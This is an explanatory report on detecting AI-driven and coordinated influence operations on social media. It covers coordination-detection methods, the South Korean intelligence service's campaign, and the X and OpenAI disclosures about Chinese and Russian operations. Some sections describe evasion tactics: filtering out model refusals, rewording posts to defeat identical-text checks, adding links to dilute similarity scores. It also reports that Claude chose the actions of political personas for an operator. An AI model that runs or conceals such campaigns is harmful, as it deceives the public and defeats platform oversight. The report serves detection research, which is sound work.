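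Timing and shared content connected the accounts. Within a day after war broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel in February 2026, they switched from local politics to pro-Iranian propaganda, and they shared the same footage and hashtags. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) report in *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles to manipulate* that one supposedly British account copied another's post and left a Farsi character in a hashtag.

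The metadata resembled that of the AI-driven networks in some ways. Most of the accounts were less than a year old, according to Fox News' *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts*. The 13 Latina accounts posted nearly the same amount at nearly the same times, always through X's web app. X's connection data linked five accounts in the network to its "Iran Android App" and ten to its "West Asia Android App".

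The Iranian accounts also posted far more than the AI-driven ones. The 47 Iranian accounts on X produced 59,403 original posts, an average of about 1,260 each, compared with about 190 for each AI-driven account in *Digital Yard Signs*. The comparison is rough because the posts cover different periods, but anyone who treated high posting volume as a sign of AI would have picked the wrong network.

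The Iranian operation also seems to have had more contact with real people. Clemson's Ella Murray told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that real Scottish and Irish users interacted with the accounts. The Jerusalem Post reports that the accounts got thousands of reposts and could have reached millions of users, though the study described their reach as relatively limited. X later suspended most of the accounts.

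In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) studied an operation in which more than 50 X accounts urged Iranians to overthrow their government. They concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely responsible. They describe AI videos and images but do not report that a model wrote the posts.

Linvill's team had found the first 37 accounts without relying on a leaked prompt. The accounts posted at the same hours, used X's web app, shared identical strings of hashtags and hid who ran them. All were created in 2023, and almost all posted nothing until January 2025. Metadata helped expose an influence operation that used AI, but only by showing that the accounts were connected.

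Most of this operation's posts attracted little attention, but one calling on people to free the inmates of Tehran's Evin Prison received 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. An AI-generated video of Israel's strike on the prison, which one account posted while the bombing was reportedly still under way, fooled several international news outlets. The video was the operation's largest known success, and that success had little to do with how well the accounts imitated people.

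### No common metadata signature

If AI-driven accounts had their own metadata signature, these networks should share a pattern that other accounts lack. The table compares four networks with AI-written text and the Iranian network.

| Network | Age of accounts | Posting pattern | AI-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 | mostly over seven years | mix of original tweets, replies and retweets | yes |
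| Digital Yard Signs | a few months | replies only | yes |
| PromptPasta | created in batches | replies only, mostly on weekdays | probably |
| Green Cicada, 2026 | Australian accounts stolen from real people | local topics mixed with pro-China posts | yes |
| Iranian network, 2026 | mostly under a year | Latina accounts posted at nearly identical times | no sign of it |

The four networks have no obvious pattern in common. Two posted only replies, but fox8 did not. Replying to popular posts is also a sensible tactic for any account with few followers, whether a person or an AI writes the text. A classifier trained on the accounts in *Digital Yard Signs* would learn to flag new accounts that only reply, and it would probably miss both fox8 and the stolen Australian accounts.

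Accounts within the same network have the clearest similarities, such as shared creation dates or working hours. The Iranian accounts also had similarities of this kind, so such similarities are signs of central organisation rather than AI writing. Four networks are too few to rule out a subtler signature. To look for one, researchers could train a classifier on the metadata of three networks and test it on the fourth, as in a leave-one-botnet-out test.

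### What the discovered networks leave out

Researchers found these networks because the operators made mistakes or left visible patterns. Operators who avoided both are missing from the evidence, and their accounts may look quite different.

Suppose a language model produces a telltale error, such as a refusal, once in every 1,000 posts. A network of 500 accounts that each post 150 times would publish about 75 of these errors, and somebody would probably notice. If the operator adds a filter that catches 99% of them, the network would publish an average of 0.75, and if the errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that it would publish none. The two networks could have identical metadata, but researchers would probably find only the one without the filter.

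Such a filter is easy to build. Yang and Menczer point out that simple keyword matching would have stopped many of fox8's leaks. But different models produce different mistakes, so a filter for "as an AI language model" would have missed Dolphin's notes about following instructions. Operators can still block a mistake once they have seen it, and CyberCX observed Green Cicada's operators correcting their errors over time.

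Even within fox8, the sample is incomplete. All 1,140 accounts had posted the telltale phrase. Yang and Menczer counted 1,205 self-revealing tweets among the accounts' recent posts, so most accounts had apparently slipped only once. If slips happened at random, the botnet probably contained many other accounts that never slipped. The follower counts are consistent with this, since each account had 74 followers on average and only about 14 of those were among the 1,140.

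Self-revealing tweets are also a biased sample of what the operators asked for. About 81% of fox8's self-revealing tweets came from requests for harmful or hateful content. Yang and Menczer warn that this does not mean most of the botnet's posts were hateful, because a model is more likely to refuse a malicious request than a harmless one.

Other networks were found through metadata. Linvill's team grouped the first accounts in the anti-government Iranian operation partly because they shared posting hours and a creation year, and Alethea's software relied on account attributes and behaviour. These cases show that some operators leave such patterns, but not how common the patterns are among AI-driven accounts, because a network without them would have been much less likely to be found.

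Many of the cases also depend on one group of researchers, Clemson's Media Forensics Hub. The team published *Digital Yard Signs* and the two 2026 reports, supplied the first accounts for the study by Fittarelli and colleagues, and helped to detect the network that Bot Blocker studied. Its *Media Forensics Hub Reports* also lists a 2024 study of an AI-assisted network that supported Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. The known cases therefore partly reflect which countries, languages and clues this team looks at. All of them are wholly or mainly on Twitter/X, so they provide little evidence about AI-driven accounts on TikTok or Facebook.

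Searching has also become harder. Yang and Menczer found fox8 with a tool that let researchers search Twitter's full archive. They warned that the end of free access could make it impossible to repeat the study or find similar botnets. For their quantitative analysis, Fittarelli and colleagues used Clemson's access to X data through an authorised outside company. A fall in the number of published cases could therefore mean that fewer people can look for them.

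The low engagement of most discovered networks is also weak evidence that AI-driven accounts fail in general, because an operator careless enough to post a model's refusal may be careless about persuasion too. Linvill told NBC News that "bad actors are just learning how to do this now" and would improve, according to Reader Supported News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*. There is some sign that they have improved. Two Six Technologies compared pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and reports that operators are adapting with accounts that behave more like humans. But the company found these accounts with machine-learning models, so its results also leave out any accounts the models could not recognise.

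A random sample of accounts would avoid much of this selection. Yang and Menczer came closest to this when they tested 1,986 accounts, and they found only a few suspicious accounts among the 250 with the highest scores. That suggests AI-driven accounts were uncommon among English-language users in May 2023, as the researchers also believed. But the test depended on a poor text detector followed by human inspection, and even experts could not easily recognise fox8's accounts one at a time. The result is also more than three years old.

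A platform can check for shared devices and network addresses even when an operator makes no visible mistakes. For example, X announced in August 2026 that it had identified a suspected Chinese bot farm (DiResta, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*). Two years earlier, CyberCX had warned that a more mature version of Green Cicada would be extremely difficult for anyone except X to detect.

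## Studies that look for groups of accounts acting together

Researchers recognised several AI-driven networks by similarities between accounts, such as shared creation dates or working hours. Coordination detection systematically compares accounts to find such similarities. It needs no labelled examples of bots, and it can find accounts that people run by hand.

### Why groups reveal more than single accounts

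Suppose that one in every 1,000 accounts on a platform was created on 3 March. That date is not evidence against any single account. But suppose researchers pick 20 accounts because they all praise the same minister, and then find that all 20 were created on 3 March. If the accounts were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 10^60.

The shared date is strong evidence only because the researchers chose the 20 accounts without looking at it. A search of a million accounts for that date would find about 1,000, most with no connection to one another.

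*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) cites the argument that many accounts may share the same link, but are unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time unless they are coordinating. It also describes a search for propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation. The search connected accounts if they retweeted the same message within ten seconds of its appearance.

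### How coordination detection works

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a recorded action or trait that independent people would rarely share. It can be a link, an image, a posting time, a profile picture or a creation date. Leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
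2. Connect each account to every trace it left, for example to every web address it shared.
3. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is, giving less weight to popular items.
4. Keep only the strongest connections between accounts.
5. Find the clusters that remain and inspect them by hand.

Take a dataset of 1,000 accounts, of which 500 shared a popular news story. Six obscure articles also appear in the data, and only five accounts shared each of them. Four of the accounts posted these links:

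| Account | Popular story | Obscure articles |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | yes | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | yes | 2, 3, 4 |
| D | yes | 5, 6 |

A common way to weight a link is to take the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. The popular story gets a weight of ln(1,000 / 500) = 0.69, and each obscure article gets ln(1,000 / 5) = 5.30. If each account posts each link once, the cosine similarity of two accounts is:

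similarity = (sum of squared weights of the links both shared) / √(sum for one account × sum for the other)

Accounts A and C both shared the popular story and articles 2 and 3, so the sum over their shared links is 0.69² + 2 × 5.30², or about 56.6. The same sum over all the links each account shared is about 84.7, so their similarity is 56.6 / 84.7 = 0.67.

| Pair | Similarity with equal weights | Similarity with popular links discounted |
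|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and C, B and C | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| D and any other account | 0.29 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.5, A, B and C form a cluster that excludes D. One person might run all three accounts, or they might belong to three members of a local group who read the same newsletter. The similarity scores would be the same in both cases, so the procedure ends with a manual check.

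Pacheco and colleagues tried several kinds of trace, including screen names. An account can change its name for legitimate reasons, but in March 2017 they saw 23 accounts take the same name within five days. In another cluster, six accounts switched among seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. These accounts appeared to be raising money from both political sides.

In other cases the team kept the strongest 0.5% or 1% of connections. Keeping a fixed percentage always leaves some accounts in the results, even in a debate with no hidden campaign, so a cluster found this way is weak evidence of one by itself. Requiring more activity from each account can reduce errors, but it also excludes accounts that post little.

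### South Korea's intelligence service

Before South Korea's presidential election in December 2012, agents of the National Intelligence Service posed as ordinary citizens on Twitter to support the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. Researchers call this political astroturfing. An opposition politician discovered one agent in an off-site office, and the agent locked herself in and deleted files. Prosecutors later recovered account names and passwords from emails, and the court proceedings listed the accounts.

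*Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) found 702 of the listed accounts in a 10% sample of tweets from that year. The labels came from the agents' own files, not from the accounts' behaviour, so this case avoids the circular labelling that weakens many bot studies.

The accounts tweeted mostly during office hours and less at weekends, when ordinary users were more active. Their activity dropped sharply after the agent's discovery on 11 December, although the election was still several days away. Their numeric IDs, which Twitter assigned in ascending order, showed that many were created in the same short periods. Agents testified that they routinely created 20 or more accounts at once.

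Keller and colleagues also looked for "co-tweeting", in which two accounts post the same original text within a minute. About 45,000 of the campaign's 100,000 original tweets appeared on more than one of its accounts, and more than half of the matches were posted in the same second. Many agents used TweetDeck, a program that can control several accounts together. *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (Stier, Keller and colleagues, 2020) reports 153,632 cases of co-tweeting by pairs of campaign accounts, and none in a similar-sized group of ordinary Korean-speaking users.

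The researchers attribute this copying to the agents' incentives. Supervisors asked for figures such as tweets sent and followers gained but apparently did not reward believable personas, so agents who had to fill many accounts reused the same text.

Nobody could run Botometer on the campaign, because the accounts no longer existed. In a supplement, Keller and colleagues tested a rule from earlier research that treats any account averaging more than 50 tweets a day as a bot. The rule caught 94 of the 702 known campaign accounts, or 13%, and also flagged more than 14,500 accounts that the researchers had no reason to connect with the campaign. Stier and colleagues applied the same threshold to eight campaigns with more than 20,000 accounts in total and caught between 0% and 18% of the accounts in each.

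A trained classifier might do better than this crude rule. Pacheco and colleagues had scores from Botometer or BotometerLite for three of their case studies. The accounts they suspected of coordinating tended to score higher than others, but in two of the three cases most of them had human-like scores. Because the suspected accounts were not a verified list, the result does not measure Botometer's recall on a known campaign.

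Keller and colleagues then used the known accounts to look for others. When they hid a fifth of the known accounts and searched for them using the rest, they recovered 85% of the hidden accounts on average. In the full data they identified 834 further suspects (the paper's introduction gives 921). Fewer than 10% of the suspects were still active when the team checked, compared with 40% of random accounts, which fits the intelligence service's rush to shut down its accounts.

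Some of the suspects may still have had no part in the campaign. The largest cluster of co-tweeting accounts had 730 members. Only 68 were on the court's list, and the researchers counted the rest as suspects. An account could enter that cluster by matching any one member, even if it never matched a known campaign account. The suspects' most frequent word was "journalist", and their top 50 terms included the datelines of two Korean news agencies. An ordinary automated news feed would post the same text, but some known campaign accounts did too.

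### Campaigns in many countries

Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, tested whether the South Korean patterns appeared elsewhere. They gathered 46 campaigns, all but one from data that Twitter had released, and analysed the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. An account counted as detected if it met either of two conditions:

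- It posted the same original text as another account within a minute.
- It retweeted the same message as another account within a minute, and the pair did so at least ten times.

Among accounts with more than ten tweets, this simple test detected an average of 74% of those in each campaign. It detected more than 80% of the accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency aimed at the United States. Some of these accounts posed as Black Lives Matter activists and others as right-wing Americans, yet Stier and colleagues found 1,661 identical tweets across the two groups. The overlap arose partly because both groups joined a debate about the lack of black Oscar nominees.

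To estimate the test's false positive rate, Schoch and colleagues sampled ordinary users who lived in the targeted country and tweeted about as often as the campaign accounts. For a stricter comparison, they used people who had also posted the campaign's hashtags. In the American case, the test flagged about 1% of ordinary users. If 100 of 10,000 accounts in a debate belonged to a campaign, a test with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 80 accounts and wrongly flag 99, a precision of 45%. The classifier in the earlier example, with the same recall but a 5% false positive rate, had a precision of only 14%.

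The false positive rate could be higher on a whole platform. Each comparison group was only as large as the campaign, and the number of pairs that could match grows much faster than the number of accounts. A thousand accounts form about 500,000 pairs, while 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion. In the full South Korean data, Keller and colleagues found clusters of unrelated bots, and clusters of accounts that had posted stock phrases asking new users to follow them back.

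The 74% figure might also be too high if Twitter found the campaigns by looking for the same patterns. Twitter did not reveal its exact methods, but it mentioned private data such as IP addresses, and tips from other companies and police. It also released parts of an Iranian campaign months apart, even though accounts in different parts had posted identical tweets. This suggests Twitter was not systematically matching text at the time. The South Korean accounts were identified from seized files, so this objection does not apply to them.

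### The 2024 American election

To study the 2024 election, Minici, Cinus and colleagues at the University of Southern California collected 17.8 million tweets by 2.7 million users between May and July (*Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, 2024). They connected accounts that had shared similar sets of links, then kept those with the highest eigenvector centrality, which left 34 accounts. An account has high eigenvector centrality if it resembles many accounts that also resemble many others.

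Inspecting the accounts produced better evidence than the similarity scores alone. Fifteen of the accounts had the same sentence in their profiles, with "click" misspelled as "clik". The network sent people to a YouTube channel and six imitation news sites, four of which carried the same articles. Four accounts shared AI-generated images, but the study gives no evidence about whether a model wrote the posts. By late October, X had suspended eight accounts and restricted two.

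According to *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (Lee, 2024), the team chose the strict threshold to avoid wrongly accusing people, so the 34 accounts are likely a small sample of the coordinated activity.

*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) extended the work to Telegram and Facebook and searched separately for accounts with similar links and accounts with similar text. The two searches found almost entirely different accounts, with an overlap of 1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and zero on Facebook.

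The team also used a classifier to estimate how much of the text was AI-generated. Coordinated accounts posted more AI-generated text than other accounts on Telegram, less on Facebook and about as much on X, so AI writing was not a dependable sign of coordination in this data.

### Activists, fans and news networks

People who honestly support the same cause also act together. Cinus and colleagues identified 16 Facebook accounts by their similar text, and all 16 belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning news network. Pages with one owner have an obvious reason to post the same material, and the researchers found almost nothing misleading in these posts. The accounts were coordinated, but they do not seem to have been "inauthentic", the word used in the study's title.

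The study's link search on X has a similar problem. It found 19 accounts that shared 880 links to Fox News and 13 to the next most-shared site. Many of their profiles expressed similar religious and conservative views. The accounts could be a covert network, but devoted Fox News readers might look much the same.

Pacheco and colleagues searched tweets from the 2018 midterms for accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags on the same day. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. If the users had signed up knowingly, their accounts were coordinated and partly automated but not deceptive.

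Some tests for coordination are less likely than others to flag genuine campaigns. Schoch and colleagues examined a German campaign in which people posted personal messages to encourage vaccination against COVID-19. Participants made matching posts within a minute of each other about as rarely as random users did. Supporters who respond to their friends tend to post over a longer period and in their own words. Ordinary retweeting was a much poorer test and produced the most false alarms, because many people independently pass on the same popular message.

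### Traces that survive generated text

Language models weaken part of the explanation for why hidden campaigns leave traces. Keller and colleagues argued that disguising a campaign had three drawbacks: writing different versions of a message took time, spreading posts out meant fewer messages in a given period, and unrelated posts could drown out the main point. A model can reword a message in almost no time, but it does not remove the other two drawbacks.

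Co-tweeting is the easiest trace to hide, because it requires identical text. An operator could eliminate almost all such matches by having a model reword every post. Simultaneous retweets would remain, because a retweet contains no new wording. The 74% average in the study by Schoch and colleagues counts accounts that either test caught, so it does not show how many the retweet test would catch alone.

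Researchers can compare meaning instead of exact words. Cinus and colleagues used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they kept pairs of accounts with an average similarity of at least 0.95. Reworded posts may score lower. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but also more posts from real supporters who make the same argument.

In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues suggested that an operator could paraphrase messages with GPT-2, an early language model. They looked for accounts that shared the same hashtag sequences, because a campaign that reworded its posts would probably still use the same hashtags to reach its audience. However, an operator can also tell a model to vary the hashtags or leave them out.

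The table gives the likely effect on each trace, based on how the methods work. No study has measured all of these effects on real AI-driven accounts.

| Trace | A model only rewords the posts | Agents also plan their own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | mostly disappears | mostly disappears |
| Shared links or hashtags | remains | remains if the campaign must promote them |
| Same accounts retweeted or answered | remains | may weaken |
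| Posts within seconds of each other | remains | may disappear |
| Creation dates in a burst | remains | remains unless the operator staggers or buys accounts |

A campaign's purpose limits how much it can hide. If a client pays for shares of a particular article, the accounts have to share it, but they can hide the link among others. In the earlier example, accounts A and B had a similarity of 1.00. If each added nine equally rare links that the other did not post, their similarity would fall to 0.25, below the threshold of 0.5. Only three of each account's 13 links would then promote the campaign.

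A campaign that spreads an opinion without promoting a website leaves fewer traces of this kind. The PromptPasta accounts varied their wording and posted no links, so searching for matching text or shared links would not have exposed the whole network. However, the accounts' creation dates and working hours still matched.

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* describes metadata and network analysis as ineffective against sophisticated AI bots. It cites the fox8 study, which tested Botometer and text detectors but did not test methods for detecting coordination. The fox8 accounts linked to the same three websites and often followed one another, so a search for groups might have found many of them without analyzing their writing.

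### Simulated agents that coordinate

Agents that plan separately may still look coordinated. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how such agents behave on a simulated social network. Ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag, while 40 others played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's views. Each agent chose for itself whether to post, comment, re-share or follow.

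The researchers gave the campaign agents different amounts of information:

- In the simplest version, they knew only their goal.
- In another version, they also knew which accounts were their teammates.
- In the most organised version, they met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics. A separate agent then ranked the proposals and chose five.

The agents coordinated more as they received more information, although nobody had told them how to coordinate. They interacted more with one another, their posts became more alike, and they re-shared more of the same messages. Knowing who their teammates were led to almost as much coordination as holding regular meetings.

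The researchers measured shared re-posts with the same weighting and cosine similarity that coordination detection uses, so agents that knew their teammates should be easier to detect on this measure. An operator could weaken this signal by not telling agents about one another, but the hashtag spread more slowly when agents knew less.

These results probably do not show how well a careful operator could hide, because nobody instructed the agents to avoid detection. The study also measured similarity without testing how many real users a detector would wrongly flag. The simulation advanced in fixed rounds, so it could not show whether agents would post within seconds of each other. It had only 50 agents, and each version ran only three times.

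The student competition with AI bots could provide a larger test. Vassar and colleagues let each team run up to 40 bots on a shared platform, and the organisers know which team owned each account. Researchers could check whether a coordination detector groups each team's bots together. The study does not report such a test, although it suggests adding a defensive phase to future competitions.

### Forecasts about AI swarms

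Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, make the best-known argument that AI agents will defeat current coordination detection. The article, published in *Science* in 2026, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals with varied content, and adapt to people's responses. These agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

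It argues that older detection methods look for suspiciously similar accounts, and that agents with realistic profile pictures, local slang and different posting rhythms could avoid these similarities. Operators could also train agents to imitate the statistical patterns of a real grassroots movement. Since genuine movements often produce sudden bursts of activity too, investigators might be unable to tell the two apart.

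This is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional. They report no experiment in which a swarm evaded a coordination detector.

The article's main historical example is the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign in 2016. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues treat this as a sign that cost and slow adjustment limited human-run operations, and that AI could remove those limits. But if the campaign failed because its accounts reached few people who could be persuaded, cheaper posts would not necessarily help.

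The article also suggests that swarms could test many versions of a message and quickly spread the most successful ones. If hundreds of accounts changed their arguments or targets soon after one version succeeded, investigators might be able to use those changes to link the accounts, even if every post was worded differently.

Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms search live traffic continuously for unusual coordination and submit their detectors to public audits. They expect operators to adapt, so they aim to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, not to stop every one.

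## Disclosures by platforms and AI companies

Accounts that reword every post and stagger their timing may still sign in from the same computer. Platforms record sign-ins, devices, network addresses and payments. AI companies record prompts and the accounts that sent them, and police sometimes seize an operator's servers. Outsiders rarely see these records, so they depend on what companies and governments choose to publish.

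### What each private record can establish

| Record | Who holds it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins, devices, network addresses | platform | the same people or machines run accounts that look unrelated | who employs them, and whether AI writes the posts |
| Payments and sign-up details | platform | several accounts share a card, phone number or email domain | the real customer, if the operator uses a reseller or front company |
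| Prompts, outputs, uploaded files | AI company | a model wrote a particular text, and what the operator asked for | whether anybody posted or read the text |
| Seized servers and software | police | how the operator created and controlled accounts | what the operator did with other tools |

One browser signing in to 300 supposedly unconnected accounts is strong evidence of a single operator, however human the posts look. A shared network address is weaker evidence, because thousands of people on a university or mobile network can share one address.

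Neither record shows who is paying. DiResta, who analysed account takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes that such signals could make Twitter confident that a network operated from China. They did not always establish who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

Platforms usually cannot confirm that an AI model wrote a post, but an AI company can confirm that its own model did if it finds the same comment in a customer's chat history and on X. The company has no such record when an operator runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on a private machine. When the operator of the pro-Trump network in *Digital Yard Signs* switched from OpenAI's model to Dolphin, OpenAI would have had no record of the later prompts.

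Many operators use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who did so, and OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that made videos with other companies' tools. A single AI company may therefore see only part of an operation.

### X's announcement of 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". In the statement, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, X described a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. X said that 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" about American AI and energy policy. These 200 accounts claimed that data centres were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid. Some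 of their posts included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense.

X named no accounts or operators. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X also did not give details of the ties to China, provide figures for reach or say what the other accounts were doing.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) had already described what appears to be part of the same operation, which it calls "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, mostly asked for comments in English, and used VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from China. They also had ChatGPT edit their work reports. OpenAI concluded that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

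These records also show how the operators planned to avoid detection. One work report about Facebook recommended building believable personas around daily life, creating backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice coordination. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. These requests are direct evidence that the operators intended to automate accounts, which public metadata can only suggest.

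At least two of the example images that X published had appeared in OpenAI's report, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). Darren Linvill of Clemson University then looked for the posts themselves. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* explains that he used a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts and searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. (In a capacity auction, power plants bid to be available in a future year.)

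The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Most were links, including several to local news coverage of a real auction. Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts, and none had received any engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

The three accounts of the operation answer different questions:

| Question | X | OpenAI | Linvill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the accounts? | "suspected Chinese" operators | probably a private Chinese company with government clients | the same operation that OpenAI reported |
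| Were they automated? | called them a bot farm but published no evidence | operators asked for code to automate logins and interactions | not examined |
| Did AI produce the posts? | some cartoons | comments and images | not examined |
| How many people did they reach? | no figures | no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operation | zero engagement on at least 59 accounts |

Linvill's check is the best public evidence about reach, but he searched for one hashtag, so he may have missed accounts that posted about data centres without it. Zero engagement also does not prove his stronger claim that "no real humans saw these posts", because people can read a post without liking it. Still, each account made only two or three posts and got no visible response, so the audience was probably tiny.

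A bot classifier would have had difficulty detecting these accounts. They posted far too little to look hyperactive, and three posts show almost nothing about an account's habits. Frequent links were one of the older signs of a bot, but a new user who shares two news stories has the same record. X may have caught the accounts through sign-up or sign-in data, but it has not explained its method.

The 0.1% figure is also hard to interpret. A farm of 200,000 accounts that posted about hundreds of subjects could easily include 200 that posted about almost any topic in the news. To judge whether data centres were a special target, outsiders would need to know how many accounts posted about other subjects.

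### Treating genuine opposition as foreign

Some politicians and news outlets drew conclusions that neither company's evidence supports. According to Benzinga (2026), Representative Anna Paulina Luna responded to X's statement by writing that division in the United States is "largely manufactured by foreign countries like China". Berrien wrote in *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* that the bots had pushed "viral claims". TechRadar wrote in its headline that the accounts had "thousands of followers", although it reported in the article that X did not disclose their reach.

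OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident database, states that the accounts spread misinformation. However, X did not call any of the claims false, and TechSpot cites research showing that electricity prices have risen sharply near data centres. The entry's title also describes the bot farm as "AI-driven", but X did not report that AI was running the accounts.

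Other sources show that American opposition to data centres is large. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March. A few accounts that posted in January and received no engagement cannot plausibly explain this later rise.

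Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who froze data-centre construction that month, said he had acted because of his constituents and that "none of that has anything to do with China". DiResta compares the reaction to X's announcement to the way some people on the American left blamed "Russian bots" after 2016.

Some Chinese activity went beyond the accounts that X and OpenAI reported. Graphika, a social media analysis company, found 119 inauthentic accounts on ten platforms that posted AI-generated material about subjects including data centres, according to Radio Big Boy (2026). Graphika linked them to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese state-affiliated operation. But when NPR asked Linvill in June about a coordinated Chinese effort against data centres, he replied, "We haven't found much" (WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*).

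### What AI companies' threat reports measure

OpenAI rates the reach of operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One covers operations that stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond their own accounts. Category Three covers operations on several platforms, with some spread to real audiences. In higher categories, the news media pick up the message, prominent people amplify it and, at the top, it has effects such as a change in policy. The scale does not measure whether the message changed anyone's mind.

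| Operation, with date of OpenAI's report | Evidence about the operators | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | Chinese prompts, VPNs, vocabulary typical of China's public security system | Category One |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Russian prompts, VPNs, requests to hide signs of Russian authorship | lower end of Category Three |
| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Russian origin, VPNs, reports written for a superior | Category Five |

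**Tech and Tariffs.** One user described the operation's social media accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with coordinated comments. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

OpenAI also connected the campaign to X accounts that falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had been compromised. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so a search for AI-written text alone would have missed them, and the company had to link them through public behaviour. They repeatedly amplified the campaign's accounts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers.

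The International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank, had an address in Israel and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operation used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute's website. The articles on the site did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 and found 34 were copied from elsewhere. Most of the social media posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Only some of those channels posted about the institute, so many of their followers may never have seen anything about it.

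**Dark Clark.** OpenAI's October report covers a Russian operation in Latin America that aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that it was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material.

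Those internal reports are useful evidence of what the operators were trying to do but weaker evidence of success, because people reporting to a boss have a reason to exaggerate. The South Korean agents who had to produce figures for their supervisors had a similar incentive. OpenAI therefore investigated the campaigns' impact separately. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns that placed false stories in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts.

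The operation also employed people in Latin America to do research for a front organisation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they apparently did not know they were working for Russians. If such a researcher posted about the work, the account's metadata would be that of a real person. The same October report describes an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. Newspaper articles have no account metadata for a bot classifier to examine.

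Anthropic's 2025 report on the operator with more than 100 political personas remains unusually informative about behaviour because Claude chose the accounts' actions, so Anthropic could see those decisions as well as the text. A platform would have seen only the resulting likes and comments. Anthropic did not confirm who was behind the operation or publish a dataset that researchers could search for a metadata signature.

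These reports cannot show what share of influence operations use AI. They include an operator only if it chose a commercial model and the company noticed it and decided to publish. OpenAI could not determine why the Chinese operators in its June report used an American model. In February, it had reported that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasised running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. If that strategy is common, the better-organised Chinese operations may be the least likely to appear in OpenAI's records.

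### The Russian bot farm's persona software

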